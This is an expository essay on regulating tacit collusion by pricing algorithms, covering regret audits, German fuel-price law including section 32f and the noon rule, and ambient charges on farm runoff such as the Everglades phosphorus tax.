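An auditor finds high prices only after buyers have paid them. Chassang and Ortner (2023), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose intervening earlier by having each seller attach a monitoring program, called a wrapper, to its pricing software so that the two together satisfy a no-regret condition. This is a design rule, so a seller that ran its software without the wrapper would break it even if its prices were low. The regulator would not need years of sales data, but it would need to know what software each seller was running. The choice of no-regret condition matters as much as it does for an audit, because a wrapper that guaranteed only the weaker condition would leave the seller open to manipulation.

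Another approach is to train programs not to retaliate. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) compares the prices a program charges after a rival's price cut with those it charges otherwise. The difference is 0 if the program prices the same way in both situations and 1 if the two sets of prices never overlap. During training, the method subtracts a penalty from the program's profit in proportion to this difference.

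The researchers tested the method on two Q-learning sellers in the market from the 2020 experiment. Without the method, the collusion index averaged 0.88. The penalty alone lowered the index only partly, because two programs can always charge the monopoly price without retaliating. So the researchers also fed each program invented experiences in which it cut its price and nobody responded. These experiences alone had little effect, but combined with a strong enough penalty they lowered the index to about 0.003, with both prices near 1.47. The combination also worked with three sellers under a heavier penalty, although the proof that it removes retaliation covers only two sellers.

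This would be a clumsy legal requirement, because the penalty also discourages ordinary price matching. It would do little about markets like Lee's all-Claude ones, where firms seldom retaliated.

A regulator could instead test a finished program. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) freeze the sellers' programs and record what each would charge after every possible combination of past prices. They draw the results as a network, with an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow it. Some features of the network, such as how many routes run through a single point, closely track the collusion index for Q-learning programs. This method needs less data than an audit of sales but more access to the software, and it would be harder to apply to a language model whose next price depends on its own notes.

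### When programs learn from each other's prices

To prevent collusion, lawmakers might ban pricing programs from passing information to one another, even implicitly through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a complete ban can also rule out programs that compete well.

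Their argument starts from a table of the profit a shop would make at each of three prices, depending on whether a rival follows strategy X or strategy Y.

| | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival follows X | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rival follows Y | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The rival follows X for 500 days and then Y for 500. After each day, the shop's program receives data on what every price would have earned. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the program never has calibrated regret.

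- While the rival follows X, the program must charge price 1, since the rival might never change and any other price would then leave regret. It earns 250.
- After the rival changes to Y, the program can charge price 1 for at most 250 more days. Beyond that, price 1 would have lost money overall, and replacing it with price 3 would have been better.
- It cannot charge price 3 while the rival follows Y, since price 2 would have earned more on those days. It therefore charges price 2 for at least 250 days.

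The program earns at least 250 − 250 + 250 = 250, while no single price charged for all 1,000 days would have earned more than zero. The extra profit comes from changing price in step with the rival's behaviour, so the program has gained valuable information from the rival without receiving any message. The full proof replaces the scripted rival with a learning program that, like many standard ones, shifts gradually from one choice to another.

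This is a strong argument against banning every implicit exchange but a weak one against the existing bans. The authors built the game for the proof and accept that it may not resemble typical markets. They also cite kinds of price competition in which standard programs settle at an ordinary equilibrium, where a seller gains nothing from such information. They wrongly describe California's and New York's laws as complete bans on algorithms. The RealPage settlement and San Francisco's ban on private data cut off a direct supply of rivals' records, but the exchange that programs need under the theorem is of a different kind.

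Hartline and colleagues recommend statistical audits and legal protection for programs that pass. They do not want to legalise all data sharing, and they recommend closer scrutiny of vendors that pool competitors' sensitive data.

### One seller at a time

If every seller passes the audit with very low regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of prices, possibly moving together, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its own prices while the others kept theirs. In the two-seller market from the 2020 experiment, both sellers would then charge about 1.47. As with Nisan and Zerah's programs, this is because a seller with no regret must stop charging any price that always earns less than another.

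The audit also avoids the problem of dividing blame, which arises with polluters on a river, because each seller answers only for its own regret. In the markets that Gemini and DeepSeek firms shared, a Gemini firm at its average price of 1.85 would have a regret of about 0.08, and a DeepSeek firm at 1.79 would have about 0.06. A regulator could require both to lower their regret without deciding which one led or profited more.

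However, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that auditing one seller at a time can miss coordination that is visible only across sellers. A seller can also pass the audit while charging a high price by ignoring what it knows. For example, a hotel might know that Sundays are quiet but charge the same rate all week, and the auditor can only check whether that rate was a good choice on average.

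A more basic limit is that a price can pass the audit without being low. A seller with no rivals has zero regret at the monopoly price, because no other price would earn it more. If one company bought all four sellers in the market above and charged 2.05 for every product, it would pass the audit that the four separate sellers failed, and buyers would pay the same prices as before.

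## German petrol prices and intervention without an offence

If every seller passes such an audit and buyers still pay too much, a regulator has nobody to accuse. Some countries therefore let officials examine a whole market and order changes to it, even if no firm has broken a rule. Germany widened this power in 2026 after petrol prices jumped. Some of the best field evidence on pricing software had already come from the German petrol market.

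### Two stations, two programs

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a state database almost immediately. Drivers see the prices in apps, and competitors can see them too. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017.

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the economists had to infer it. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Owners might buy software just when local competition is changing for other reasons, which would distort a simple comparison. The economists therefore relied on how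 widely the rest of the station's brand had adopted the software, since a chain's national decision is unlikely to depend on conditions in one town.

Stations without a local competitor earned no more after adopting the software. Margins at stations with competitors rose by 9% on average, according to the study's 2020 version. In postal districts with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after the second adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Better demand forecasts should help a lone station too, so these results suggest that the software weakened competition.

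The study gives less evidence on how the prices rose. Some of the stations it counts as adopters may only have had a new manager with new habits. The records also don't show whether two neighbouring stations used the same vendor, punished each other's price cuts or had an agreement. A court applying a ban on agreements would need to know at least whether there was one, so drivers in a town with two such stations would find it hard to sue.

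### The test in section 32f

Section 32f of the German competition act, which parliament introduced in 2023, applies when a market shows a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition", even if there is no agreement between firms. The act's examples include barriers to entry and uniform or coordinated conduct, which can cover tacit collusion. A malfunction is continuing if it has lasted or kept recurring for three years and will probably not end within the next two.

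The 2023 version had three steps:

1. The Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, investigates an industry and publishes a report.
2. It formally finds that competition is malfunctioning. Firms can challenge this finding in court.
3. It orders remedies from firms whose conduct and importance in the market contributed significantly to the problem.

The office could use these powers only if its ordinary powers against cartels and abuse of dominance seemed insufficient. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) lists remedies ranging from giving competitors access to data and prescribing contract terms to separating a company's business units. As a last resort, the office can order a dominant company to sell part of its business.

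A result triggers intervention, as in an outcome rule, but officials have to judge how well competition works because they cannot measure it directly. The remedies can be design rules or interaction rules, which offers a response to Turner's objection that a court's only options would be to tell managers to ignore their rivals or to set the price itself.

### A case about price reports

The office first used the new power on 6 March 2025, in the wholesale fuel market. Traders there rely on two information services, Argus Media and S&P Global. Schebitz (2026) explains in *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel* that firms voluntarily report their deals, bids and offers to such services, which publish daily price quotations.

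Detailed price quotations can help sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because rivals can learn of a quiet discount on a tanker load by the next day. Shared lease data can help landlords in the same way. The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt, 2025) also saw a risk that traders could manipulate the quotations. Its earlier inquiry into the industry had found no specific violation of competition law, and it considered this the kind of case that the power to intervene without an offence was meant for.

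The office asked the services which companies and individuals supply them with prices. The services appealed, and in April 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled that they need not answer until it decides the appeals. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) sets out the court's doubts. The judges questioned whether the office can demand information at all in a section 32f case. They thought the protection of journalistic sources should outweigh the public interest in enforcing the section. They also doubted that the office could impose remedies on companies that do not trade in fuel.

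If that last doubt prevails, it will especially limit interaction rules, because the easiest way to delay or blur price information is to order whoever publishes it to do so. The office could instead order the fuel companies to report less, but it would need to know which of them report, which the services refuse to disclose.

The office halted the case at the end of April and appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, according to MLex's *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026). Schebitz reports that the court will hear the dispute on 23 February 2027. The hearing will take place almost two years after the case began and will still concern whether the office may ask its questions.

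### The fuel package

War in Iran sent oil prices up sharply from the end of February 2026, and prices at some German petrol stations rose much faster than the price of crude. Parliament passed a package of measures in about two weeks. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the package as the *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), and it took effect on 1 April.

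Its best-known part lets petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. A station that deliberately or carelessly raises a price at any other time risks a fine of up to €100,000. The rule also binds oil companies that set prices for their stations.

Another part, section 29a, bars refineries and wholesalers with market power from charging prices that unreasonably exceed their costs. In proceedings before the competition authority, the supplier has to prove its costs and how it allocates them. If its costs are far above the market norm, it also has to prove that they are reasonable.

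This reverses the approach of the price audit, which uses the plausible cost most favourable to the seller. But documenting a cost can be difficult. A refinery makes petrol, diesel and heating oil from the same barrel of crude, so the cost of a litre of petrol depends partly on how accountants divide the shared costs. Even with perfect accounts, someone has to decide how much profit is unreasonable. Rengier and Preetz, who advised a large oil company during the legislative process, note that German authorities and courts have rarely compared prices with costs because it is difficult.

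Critics in the fuel industry object that the reversed burden of proof conflicts with the presumption of innocence, since violations can lead to fines. Jeromin (2026), in *Fuel Markets in Crisis*, replies that regulators lack timely access to the companies' cost information. This is a good reason to make companies disclose their costs, but a weaker reason to fine a company whose records are merely unclear. The office's inquiries under section 29a have continued. In August the Düsseldorf court confirmed that two refineries must supply data for the office's investigation of fuel prices, according to n-tv's *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026).

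The package also rewrote section 32f for every industry. After an inquiry, the office can now find a malfunction and order remedies in a single decision. It can impose any behavioural or structural remedy necessary to reduce the malfunction, even on a company that did not contribute to it. Rengier and Preetz write that the office no longer has to consider its ordinary powers first, but under the enacted text those powers must still seem insufficient.

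### What happens at noon

The noon rule is an interaction rule, and it treats price rises and price cuts very differently. Before April, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight waves, according to Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*. A day under the rule goes as follows:

1. At noon, each station sets a new price without knowing what its rivals will charge. If the price is too high, the station can cut it within minutes. If it is too low, the station has to keep it for 24 hours. Erring on the high side is therefore safer.
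2. In the afternoon, stations see one another's prices and some cut theirs. Rivals can match a cut at once.
3. Overnight and in the morning, prices can only stay level or fall further.
4. At the next noon, everyone can raise prices again at the same moment.

High prices survive without an agreement when rivals respond quickly to a price cut. The noon rule does not slow that response, and it can make the price war last longer. Suppose A and B are petrol stations that earn the profits in the original example each hour, and both charge the high price after noon. If A cuts its price with *h* hours left until the next noon and B matches it an hour later, A earns 14 + 6(*h* − 1) by noon instead of 10*h*. At 1 p.m., with 23 hours left, the cut would cost A 84. Without the rule, both could return to the high price that evening, and the cut would cost A much less.

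An hour before noon, however, A gains 4 by cutting its price, because B has no time to respond and both can raise their prices again at noon. If B expects this, it has a reason to cut an hour earlier, and A then has a reason to cut before that. In theory, the same reasoning applies to every hour back to the previous noon, although the threat of low prices on later days can deter the cuts.

The rule also makes it less risky to lead a price rise. Before, the first station to raise its price lost customers until others followed. Now all stations can raise their prices in the same minute, which they know in advance.

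### Two models of the rule

In *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, Denter (2026) shows that the rule can raise prices even at a station without competitors. The station's afternoon and evening can each be quiet or busy. In each period it sells *d* − *p* units, where *p* is its price and *d* is higher when the period is busy. Without the rule, it charges halfway between *d* and its cost per unit.

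Suppose fuel costs €1.60 a litre and *d* is 2.00 in quiet periods and 2.20 in busy ones. The station would then charge €1.80 when it is quiet and €1.90 when it is busy. Under the rule, it cannot go up to €1.90 in the evening after charging €1.80 in the afternoon. If a busy evening is as likely as a quiet one, its best price on a quiet afternoon is

(1.80 + 0.5 × 1.90) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.83

It keeps charging €1.83 if the evening is busy and cuts to €1.80 if the evening is quiet. The expected average price is €1.825 with or without the rule. Drivers are better off on balance, since they pay 7 cents less at busy times, when they buy more, and 3 cents more in quiet afternoons.

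The rule raises the average price only if demand varies much more and a busy evening is likely enough. The station then charges its busy-period price all afternoon. But under the model's conditions, that price is so high that nobody buys on a quiet afternoon. Few petrol stations would give up half a day's sales to be able to charge that price in the evening. The model therefore offers a good explanation of why stations start high, but a poor one of a general rise in prices.

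In *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, Siemroth (2026) uses a model of two competing stations to find the best hour for the one price increase allowed each day. On weekdays in February 2026, petrol cost most at 7 a.m., at 187.9 cents a litre, and least at 7 p.m., at 178.1 cents. Siemroth attributes this to commuters who have to fill up in the morning and pay little attention to prices. In the model, each station charges its cost plus a constant divided by *λ*, the share of customers who compare prices. If we assume that the cost is 150 cents a litre and that everyone compares prices at 7 p.m., the model implies that 74% do so at 7 a.m.

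In this model, the average price is lowest when stations may raise prices at 11 a.m. A station that cut its price in the evening would have to keep the low price for the next morning's commuters, so it charges the same price all day. Commuters gain and evening bargain hunters lose. The stations in Siemroth's model respond only to each other's current prices, so the model cannot show whether the rule makes tacit collusion easier.

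### Steadier prices, but not lower ones

Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after 1 April. They defined the margin as the pump price, without taxes, minus the wholesale price in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. The petrol margin rose by about 6 cents a litre, which adds roughly €3.50 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank, including value added tax. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week. Large brands raised their margins by 0.8 cents less than small and independent stations.

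The estimated increase for diesel was 2.3 cents, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 cents to a rise of about 7, so this is weak evidence that diesel drivers were unaffected.

The petrol figure is also uncertain. The rule took effect throughout Germany on the same day, so the researchers had no German stations without it for comparison, and the four weeks of data included a war and Easter. Retail prices also tend to fall more slowly than wholesale prices, which can temporarily widen margins under any rule. The sudden jump at the start of April makes it plausible that the rule raised margins, but four weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasted.

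Later assessments cover a longer period but give less detail. In *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), the cartel office reported much smaller price swings in July. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the federal government counted six or seven price changes a day and concluded that fuel had probably not become cheaper. Fuel is now cheapest in the late morning, which is easy to remember but inconvenient for many drivers. Rengier and Preetz note that people have usually filled up between 6 and 8 p.m.

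About two thirds of independent stations in an industry survey wanted to abolish the rule, according to dpa-AFX's August report *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). The Bundesrat, parliament's upper chamber, took up the question in September, according to n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). Most participants in a meeting at the economics ministry also favoured abolition, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). Stations may dislike the rule for reasons that have little to do with drivers, so their opposition is weak evidence of its effect on prices.

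### Austria and Western Australia

Germany copied the noon rule from Austria. Western Australia has a stricter rule that also limits price cuts.

| | Germany | Austria | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2026 | 2011 | 2001 |
| Price rises | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at 6 a.m., announced the day before |
| Price cuts | Any time | Any time | Once a day, at 6 a.m., announced the day before |
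| Time needed to match a rival's cut | Minutes | Minutes | A day |
| Prices shown to drivers | All stations | Cheaper half of stations | All stations, including tomorrow's prices |

Studies disagree about how the Austrian rule affects prices. Siemroth cites research that compared Austria with a weighted combination of other countries and found that prices fell substantially in the short run. Later work found that greater price transparency may have partly offset the benefit. In a laboratory experiment that Denter cites, the rule tended to raise prices and profits. Jeromin reports that the rule has little effect without other measures, such as showing drivers only the cheapest stations. Germany left out this measure, which rewards undercutting because a station has to be cheap to appear in the app.

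Western Australia's rule should do more to discourage tacit collusion, because a station that undercuts its rivals keeps its advantage for a full day. In *Petrol Prices and Australian Consumers*, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (2007) estimated that margins in Perth, the state capital, fell by about 1.9 cents a litre relative to those in eastern Australian cities after the rule took effect. It is hard to attribute the whole relative fall to the rule, because the market changed in other ways over the same years.

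The benefit did not prevent collusion later. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, followed Perth's stations for 15 years. BP, the largest chain, gradually taught its rivals a pattern in which prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by 2 cents a day. Margins rose, and the economists could explain the rise without assuming secret talks. A day's delay is short for stations that will compete for years. In the example of A and B, the high price lasted despite a lag of six weeks. The public list of everyone's prices also made it easy for BP's rivals to notice the pattern and for BP to see who followed it.

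These results suggest that an interaction rule that slows responses may have to slow them a great deal, and that publishing every price can undo part of the effect. Germany's live price database gives pricing programs and drivers the same information. Delaying the data would hinder the programs, but it would also send drivers to stations whose prices had already changed.

### British market investigations

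Britain has used a power like section 32f for much longer. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order remedies if a feature of a market has an "adverse effect on competition", meaning that it prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The CMA does not have to show that the problem has lasted three years or that its other powers are insufficient. It can also compel companies to supply information, a power that the Düsseldorf court doubted the German office has.

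Britain has used such a power against tacit collusion in cement. In 2014 the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, found that the three largest producers were coordinating their behaviour, although it did not accuse them of running a cartel. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant so that a new competitor could enter. It also delayed the publication of production data and banned the general letters in which producers announced price rises to their customers. The last two measures are interaction rules and resemble what Germany might want to do about fuel quotations.

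The British procedure can be slow. An investigation can take 18 months, or 24 with an extension, and companies can go to court afterwards. In 2009 the Competition Commission told the airport operator BAA to sell Stansted, but BAA did not sell it until 2013. In January 2026 the British government proposed merging the preliminary market study and the full investigation into a single review, decided by a committee of the CMA's board instead of an independent panel. As in Germany, the procedure would be faster and have fewer separate checks.

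### Orders for firms that broke no rule

Nine German business associations opposed the change to section 32f. In DIHK's *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* (2026), they argue that a company can hardly foresee or avoid an order that does not depend on illegal behaviour. A new firm might stay out of a market for fear of such orders, leaving buyers with even fewer sellers. The associations also say that only parliament should reshape markets.

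Foreseeability matters most for punishment, and section 32f does not punish past behaviour. A firm learns what an order requires before it can breach it. This argument is persuasive when the remedy is a delay in publishing data, but much less so when it is a forced sale, which can cost the owners more than a fine. The two kinds of remedy probably deserve different standards of proof, but the new text requires only that a remedy be necessary.

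Jeromin defends removing the link to a firm's own contribution because a malfunction often cannot be traced to any one company's conduct. In the two-station towns, for example, margins rose only where both stations had software, so neither station caused the increase alone, and an order to just one might be enough to end it. But the same text would also allow an order against a small independent station that has always undercut its rivals. Rengier and Preetz expect that constitutional and European law will require the office to respect proportionality and fault. This would rule out the worst cases but leave the courts to decide where the limit is.

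The associations also object that firms lose one of two chances to go to court, because the finding and the remedy now come in a single decision. Jeromin answers that firms can still challenge the decision, and that the challenge still suspends it. The gain in speed may be small, because the wholesale case stalled over a request for information before the office reached either of the two stages that parliament merged. The Düsseldorf court said that its doubts apply to the new version too. An explicit power to demand information would have helped the case more than the shorter procedure would.

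## Farm runoff and charges on total pollution

A power to demand information is of little use when nobody has the information. Rain washes fertiliser off fields into ditches and streams, where phosphorus from different farms mixes before it reaches the river, so an inspector who samples the river can measure the total but not how much each farm added. Economists call this nonpoint pollution, as opposed to pollution from a particular pipe or chimney.

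A regulator could tax something easier to observe, such as soil erosion, but the fields that lose the most soil are not always the ones that pollute the most. It could also order every farm to adopt the same practices, although the cheapest way to cut runoff varies from farm to farm. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985; journal version 1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson instead proposed charging every farm for the total pollution in the water, which economists now call an ambient charge.

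### Why a farm would respond to a shared bill

The idea comes from Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on teams. If three people do a job together and split the earnings equally, each gets only a third of the value of an extra hour's work, so each has a reason to slack. Changing the shares doesn't help, because a larger share for one person means a smaller share for another. Holmström showed that a team can do better if an outsider sets payments that need not add up to the value of the work. Segerson gave the regulator this role, since the charges farms pay need not add up to the damage the farms cause.

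In Segerson's scheme, each farm pays

*t* × (*X* − *S*)

where *X* is the total pollution in the water, *S* is a target and *t* is the charge per unit. If the total is below the target, the result is negative and the regulator pays the farm. The regulator can also impose a fixed fine whenever the total exceeds the target, either on top of the charge or instead of it.

Let *a* be the amount by which a farm cuts its runoff, and *C*(*a*) the cost of doing so. If every unit of runoff reaches the water, the farm chooses *a* to minimise

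*C*(*a*) + *t* × (*U* − *a* − *S*)

where *U* is what the total would be if this farm cut nothing. *U* depends on the neighbours. It affects the size of the bill, but the farm cannot change it, so it has no effect on the best choice of *a*. The farm does best to keep cutting until one more unit would cost *t*. Society as a whole does best if the farm keeps cutting until one more unit would cost as much as the damage it prevents. If *t* equals the damage per unit, these are the same point. The farm then makes the efficient cut even though it pays on everyone's pollution and nobody has measured its own.

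### Three farms on one stream

Farms A, B and C each release 20 kilograms of phosphorus a year into a stream, and every kilogram does $6 of damage. Each kilogram a farm cuts costs more than the last. After a cut of *a* kilograms, the next kilogram costs about *a* dollars at farm A, 2*a* at B and 3*a* at C.

| Charge per kilogram of the total | A cuts | B cuts | C cuts | Phosphorus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
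| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| $2 for each farm | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 56.3 |
| $6 for each farm | 6 | 3 | 2 | 49 |
| $6 for each farm, and the farms act together | 18 | 9 | 6 | 27 |

A charge of $2 splits the damage equally among the farms, but it has the same flaw as splitting a team's earnings. Each farm saves only $2 for every kilogram it cuts, so the farms make a third of the efficient cut.

At $6 each, the farms together spend $33 on cuts and prevent $66 of damage. The regulator need not know that cutting is cheapest at A, because A chooses to cut the most. But it must know the damage per kilogram and how much of each farm's runoff reaches the stream, which according to Segerson would require a model of each farm's drainage.

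The amount the regulator collects depends on the target. If the target is zero, each farm pays 6 × 49 = $294, and the regulator collects $882 for damage of $294. If the target is 49, nobody pays as long as total pollution stays within it. The incentive is the same either way, because a fiftieth kilogram would cost every farm another $6.

### Cooperation, small farms and storms

When A releases a kilogram, each of the three farms owes another $6. Acting alone, A ignores the $12 that its neighbours pay. If the farms decide together, they count the full $18, so the charge is three times too strong. They spend $297 to prevent $198 of damage, which is worse for society than having no charge. The farms still gain if the target is 49 kilograms, because the regulator has to pay each of them $132 for polluting 22 kilograms less than that.

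A charge of $2 would produce the efficient cuts if the farms acted together. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, point out that the regulator usually cannot tell whether a group cooperates, so a single rate will be too high for some groups and too low for others. They suggest letting each group choose between a low charge on its total pollution and an ordinary charge on each polluter's own emissions, which the regulator would pay to measure. In their model, groups that cooperate choose the low charge and the others choose the individual charge.

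Cooperation can also be useful, because neighbours often see what inspectors miss. Millock and Salanié describe an industrial estate in Gujarat with more than 400 chemical plants, where the estate's association used information, small fees and fines to make its members clean up. Competition law treats coordination among sellers as the harm, but a regulator that uses an ambient charge may welcome coordination among polluters if it has set the rate to account for it.

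The charge also depends on farmers noticing their own effect on the total. On a stream with three farms, A can see its cut of 6 kilograms in the total. In a basin with 3,000 farms, changes caused by rain would hide the same cut. Cutting a kilogram would still save A $6, but a farmer who thinks of the total as fixed will treat the charge as a fixed cost and cut nothing. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, therefore considers ambient charges unsuitable for car exhaust and limits the analysis to small groups, such as farms in one watershed.

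Weather also changes the total, regardless of what the farms do. If a storm adds 10 kilograms, every farm's bill rises by $60, which is ten times what C spends on its cuts in a year. Farms still have an incentive to cut pollution, because each extra kilogram costs every farm $6, and farmers have a reason not to spread fertiliser just before a storm. But a farm with little savings may go out of business after several wet years.

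Never paying farms when the total is below the target solves the cooperation problem in steady weather, since farms that act together gain nothing by cutting further. But it weakens the charge when the weather varies. If the total is below the target in half of all years, cutting a kilogram saves each farm only $3 on average. A regulator could double the rate to compensate, but it would need to know the odds of a wet year quite precisely.

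Setting a fixed fine requires similar knowledge. If cutting one more kilogram lowers the chance of missing the target by two percentage points, each farm's fine must be $6/0.02 = $300.

### Students as polluters

Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, tested a charge whose rate adjusts automatically, so the regulator does not need to know anyone's costs in advance. They recruited 160 students at the University of Tennessee, and their main results cover 128 of them in 32 anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student chose an output from 0 to 24, which stood for a firm's emissions, although the instructions did not mention pollution. Without a charge, the most profitable output was 20. The target was 48 for the group, or 12 each.

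After five rounds without a charge, members of half the groups paid a charge on their own output, and members of the other half paid on their group's total. The rate rose after rounds when the group's total exceeded 48 and fell after rounds when it was below 48. The researchers also varied the starting rate and the speed of adjustment, giving eight versions with four groups each. The table shows averages over the last eight rounds analysed. The bills are calculated from the average rates and the target.

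| | Charge on own output | Charge on group total |
|---|---|---|
| Output per student | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Rate per unit | 1,593 | 939 |
| Bill per student per round, in game money | about 19,000 | about 45,000 |

Both charges met the target on average, at rates well below the 2,400 needed if every student thought only about the current round. Some students cut more than necessary in the early rounds to bring down later rates. In one version with a charge on the total, average output dropped to 6.4 in the second round with the charge. Because students in the same group cut by different amounts, the groups did not reach the target at the lowest possible cost.

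The lower rate under the group charge partly supports Karp, who predicted that polluters would try harder to bring down a rate that they pay on everyone's emissions. Karp also showed that their bills could be smaller than under an individual charge. With four firms, that happens only if the group rate falls below a quarter of the individual rate. In the experiment the group rate was 59% of the individual rate, so the students paid more than twice as much as under the individual charge.

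These groups were small, their members had identical costs, and the experiments left out weather. Earlier experiments with fixed rates had also reached their targets, but *Tradable Permits Under Threat to Manage Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Ali, Le Grusse and Rio, 2008) notes that participants sometimes cut pollution too much. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) reports that experiments with fixed fines have gone worse. Many combinations of cuts are just enough to avoid the fine, so participants may fail to settle on the efficient one.

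### A threat instead of a bill

Segerson and Wu propose charging farms only if they fail to meet a standard voluntarily. The regulator gives them a year to meet it. If they do, nobody pays, and the same threat applies the next year. If they fail, the regulator pays to study each farm and then imposes a permanent charge on total pollution.

The threat works only if the charge would leave the farms worse off than complying voluntarily. Suppose the standard is 49 kilograms. If the charge also starts at 49, farm A can skip its cuts in the first year and save $18. Once the charge applies, all three farms make the efficient cuts and A owes no charge, so A spends only the $18 a year it would have spent voluntarily. If the charge starts at 40, A also pays 6 × 9 = $54 every year, which outweighs the $18 it saved by skipping the first year's cuts.

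But A might then count on its neighbours to meet the standard because they fear the charge. B and C could meet it without A if B cut 6.6 kilograms, for about $44 a year, and C cut 4.4 kilograms, for about $29. Under the permanent charge, they would spend $63 and $60 a year respectively. They may therefore make A's share of the cuts, and A would pay nothing. Every farm might also expect the others to fail, so that nobody cuts anything in the first year.

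Segerson and Wu prove that a regulator can rule out both outcomes by also charging for the year in which the farms missed the standard. Farm A would then owe 6 × 6 = $36 for skipping cuts that would have cost it $18. But most taxes are not retroactive, and farmers would have good reason to object to one that was.

### Sugar farms and the Everglades

Economists often cite Florida's Everglades Forever Act of 1994 as the closest real example of an ambient charge. The Everglades Agricultural Area covers about 474,000 acres south of Lake Okeechobee, and sugarcane grows on 95% of it. Phosphorus in the area's drainage water has changed the plant life of marshes that evolved with very little phosphorus.

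The Florida act taxes farmland by the acre. From 1994 to 2013, landowners received a credit for each percentage point beyond 25% that the whole area cut its phosphorus, but the credits could not reduce the tax below $24.89 an acre.

| Tax bills | Tax per acre | Credit per extra point | Cut needed for the minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | $24.89 | $0.33 | None |
| 1998–2001 | $27 | $0.54 | 29% |
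| 2002–2005 | $31 | $0.61 | about 35% |
| 2006–2013 | $35 | $0.65 | 41% |

The last column leaves out unused credits, which landowners could carry forward until 2013. To account for weather, the South Florida Water Management District compares the phosphorus the farms release each year with an estimate of what they would have released in the same rain with their 1979 to 1988 practices.

On average, the farms have far exceeded the 25% requirement. Wang, Sarley and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrient Source Control Programs in the Southern Everglades*, report that the farms released 168 tonnes of phosphorus in the year to April 2021 instead of an estimated 409, a cut of 59%. The average cut over 26 years was 57%. It was only 27% in the 2016 water year (Growing Produce, *BMPs Key to South Florida Water Quality Success*), but reached 62% in 2025 (Florida Politics, *South Florida farmers again beat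 benchmark, cut this year's phosphorus levels 62%*) and 65% in 2026 (South Florida Water Management District, 2026).

The credits probably explain little of this. If a farm with 1% of the land and 1% of the phosphorus halves its runoff, the total for the area falls by half a percentage point. At the 2006 rates, that would earn the farm about $1,500 a year on its more than 4,700 acres. The district also rounds the total to a whole percentage point, so the farm might get nothing. In Segerson's scheme, each farm would have saved the full value of the damage it prevented.

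The credits also ended after 2013, when the tax became a flat $25 an acre, and the large cuts continued. This was probably because farms had no choice, though some may have kept using improvements they had already paid for. Every landowner must have a permit, and most need a plan of approved practices, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Everglades Program* (2018). A typical sugar farm has to test its soil, keep fertiliser at least four feet from canals, trap sediment and hold back the first inch of rain before it drains its fields. UF/IFAS's *BMP Implementation and Verification* (2024) lists training and monitoring of the water that leaves the farm as further permit requirements.

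The scheme therefore combines an outcome rule for the whole area with conduct rules for each farm. If the area misses its target three years in a row, or exceeds a higher limit in a single year, the district looks for the farms that contributed most and makes them improve their plans. The neighbouring C-139 basin, mostly cattle pasture, shows why individual duties matter. It also had a collective limit but failed to meet it from 2003 to 2006. In 2010 the district required more comprehensive plans from every landowner, and by 2021 the basin had met its limit for twelve years in a row. Nobody ran a comparison without the new plans, so other changes may have helped.

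Even a 65% cut does not make the water clean enough for the Everglades. Farm runoff flows first into large artificial wetlands that remove more phosphorus. The water leaving them must contain no more than 13 parts per billion of phosphorus in three years out of five, and no more than 19 in any year. From 2021 to 2025, none of the five wetlands met both limits, according to Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*. The farms met their legal target, but lawmakers had set it at a percentage cut that farms could achieve rather than at the amount of phosphorus the marsh could tolerate.

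### From a target to individual duties

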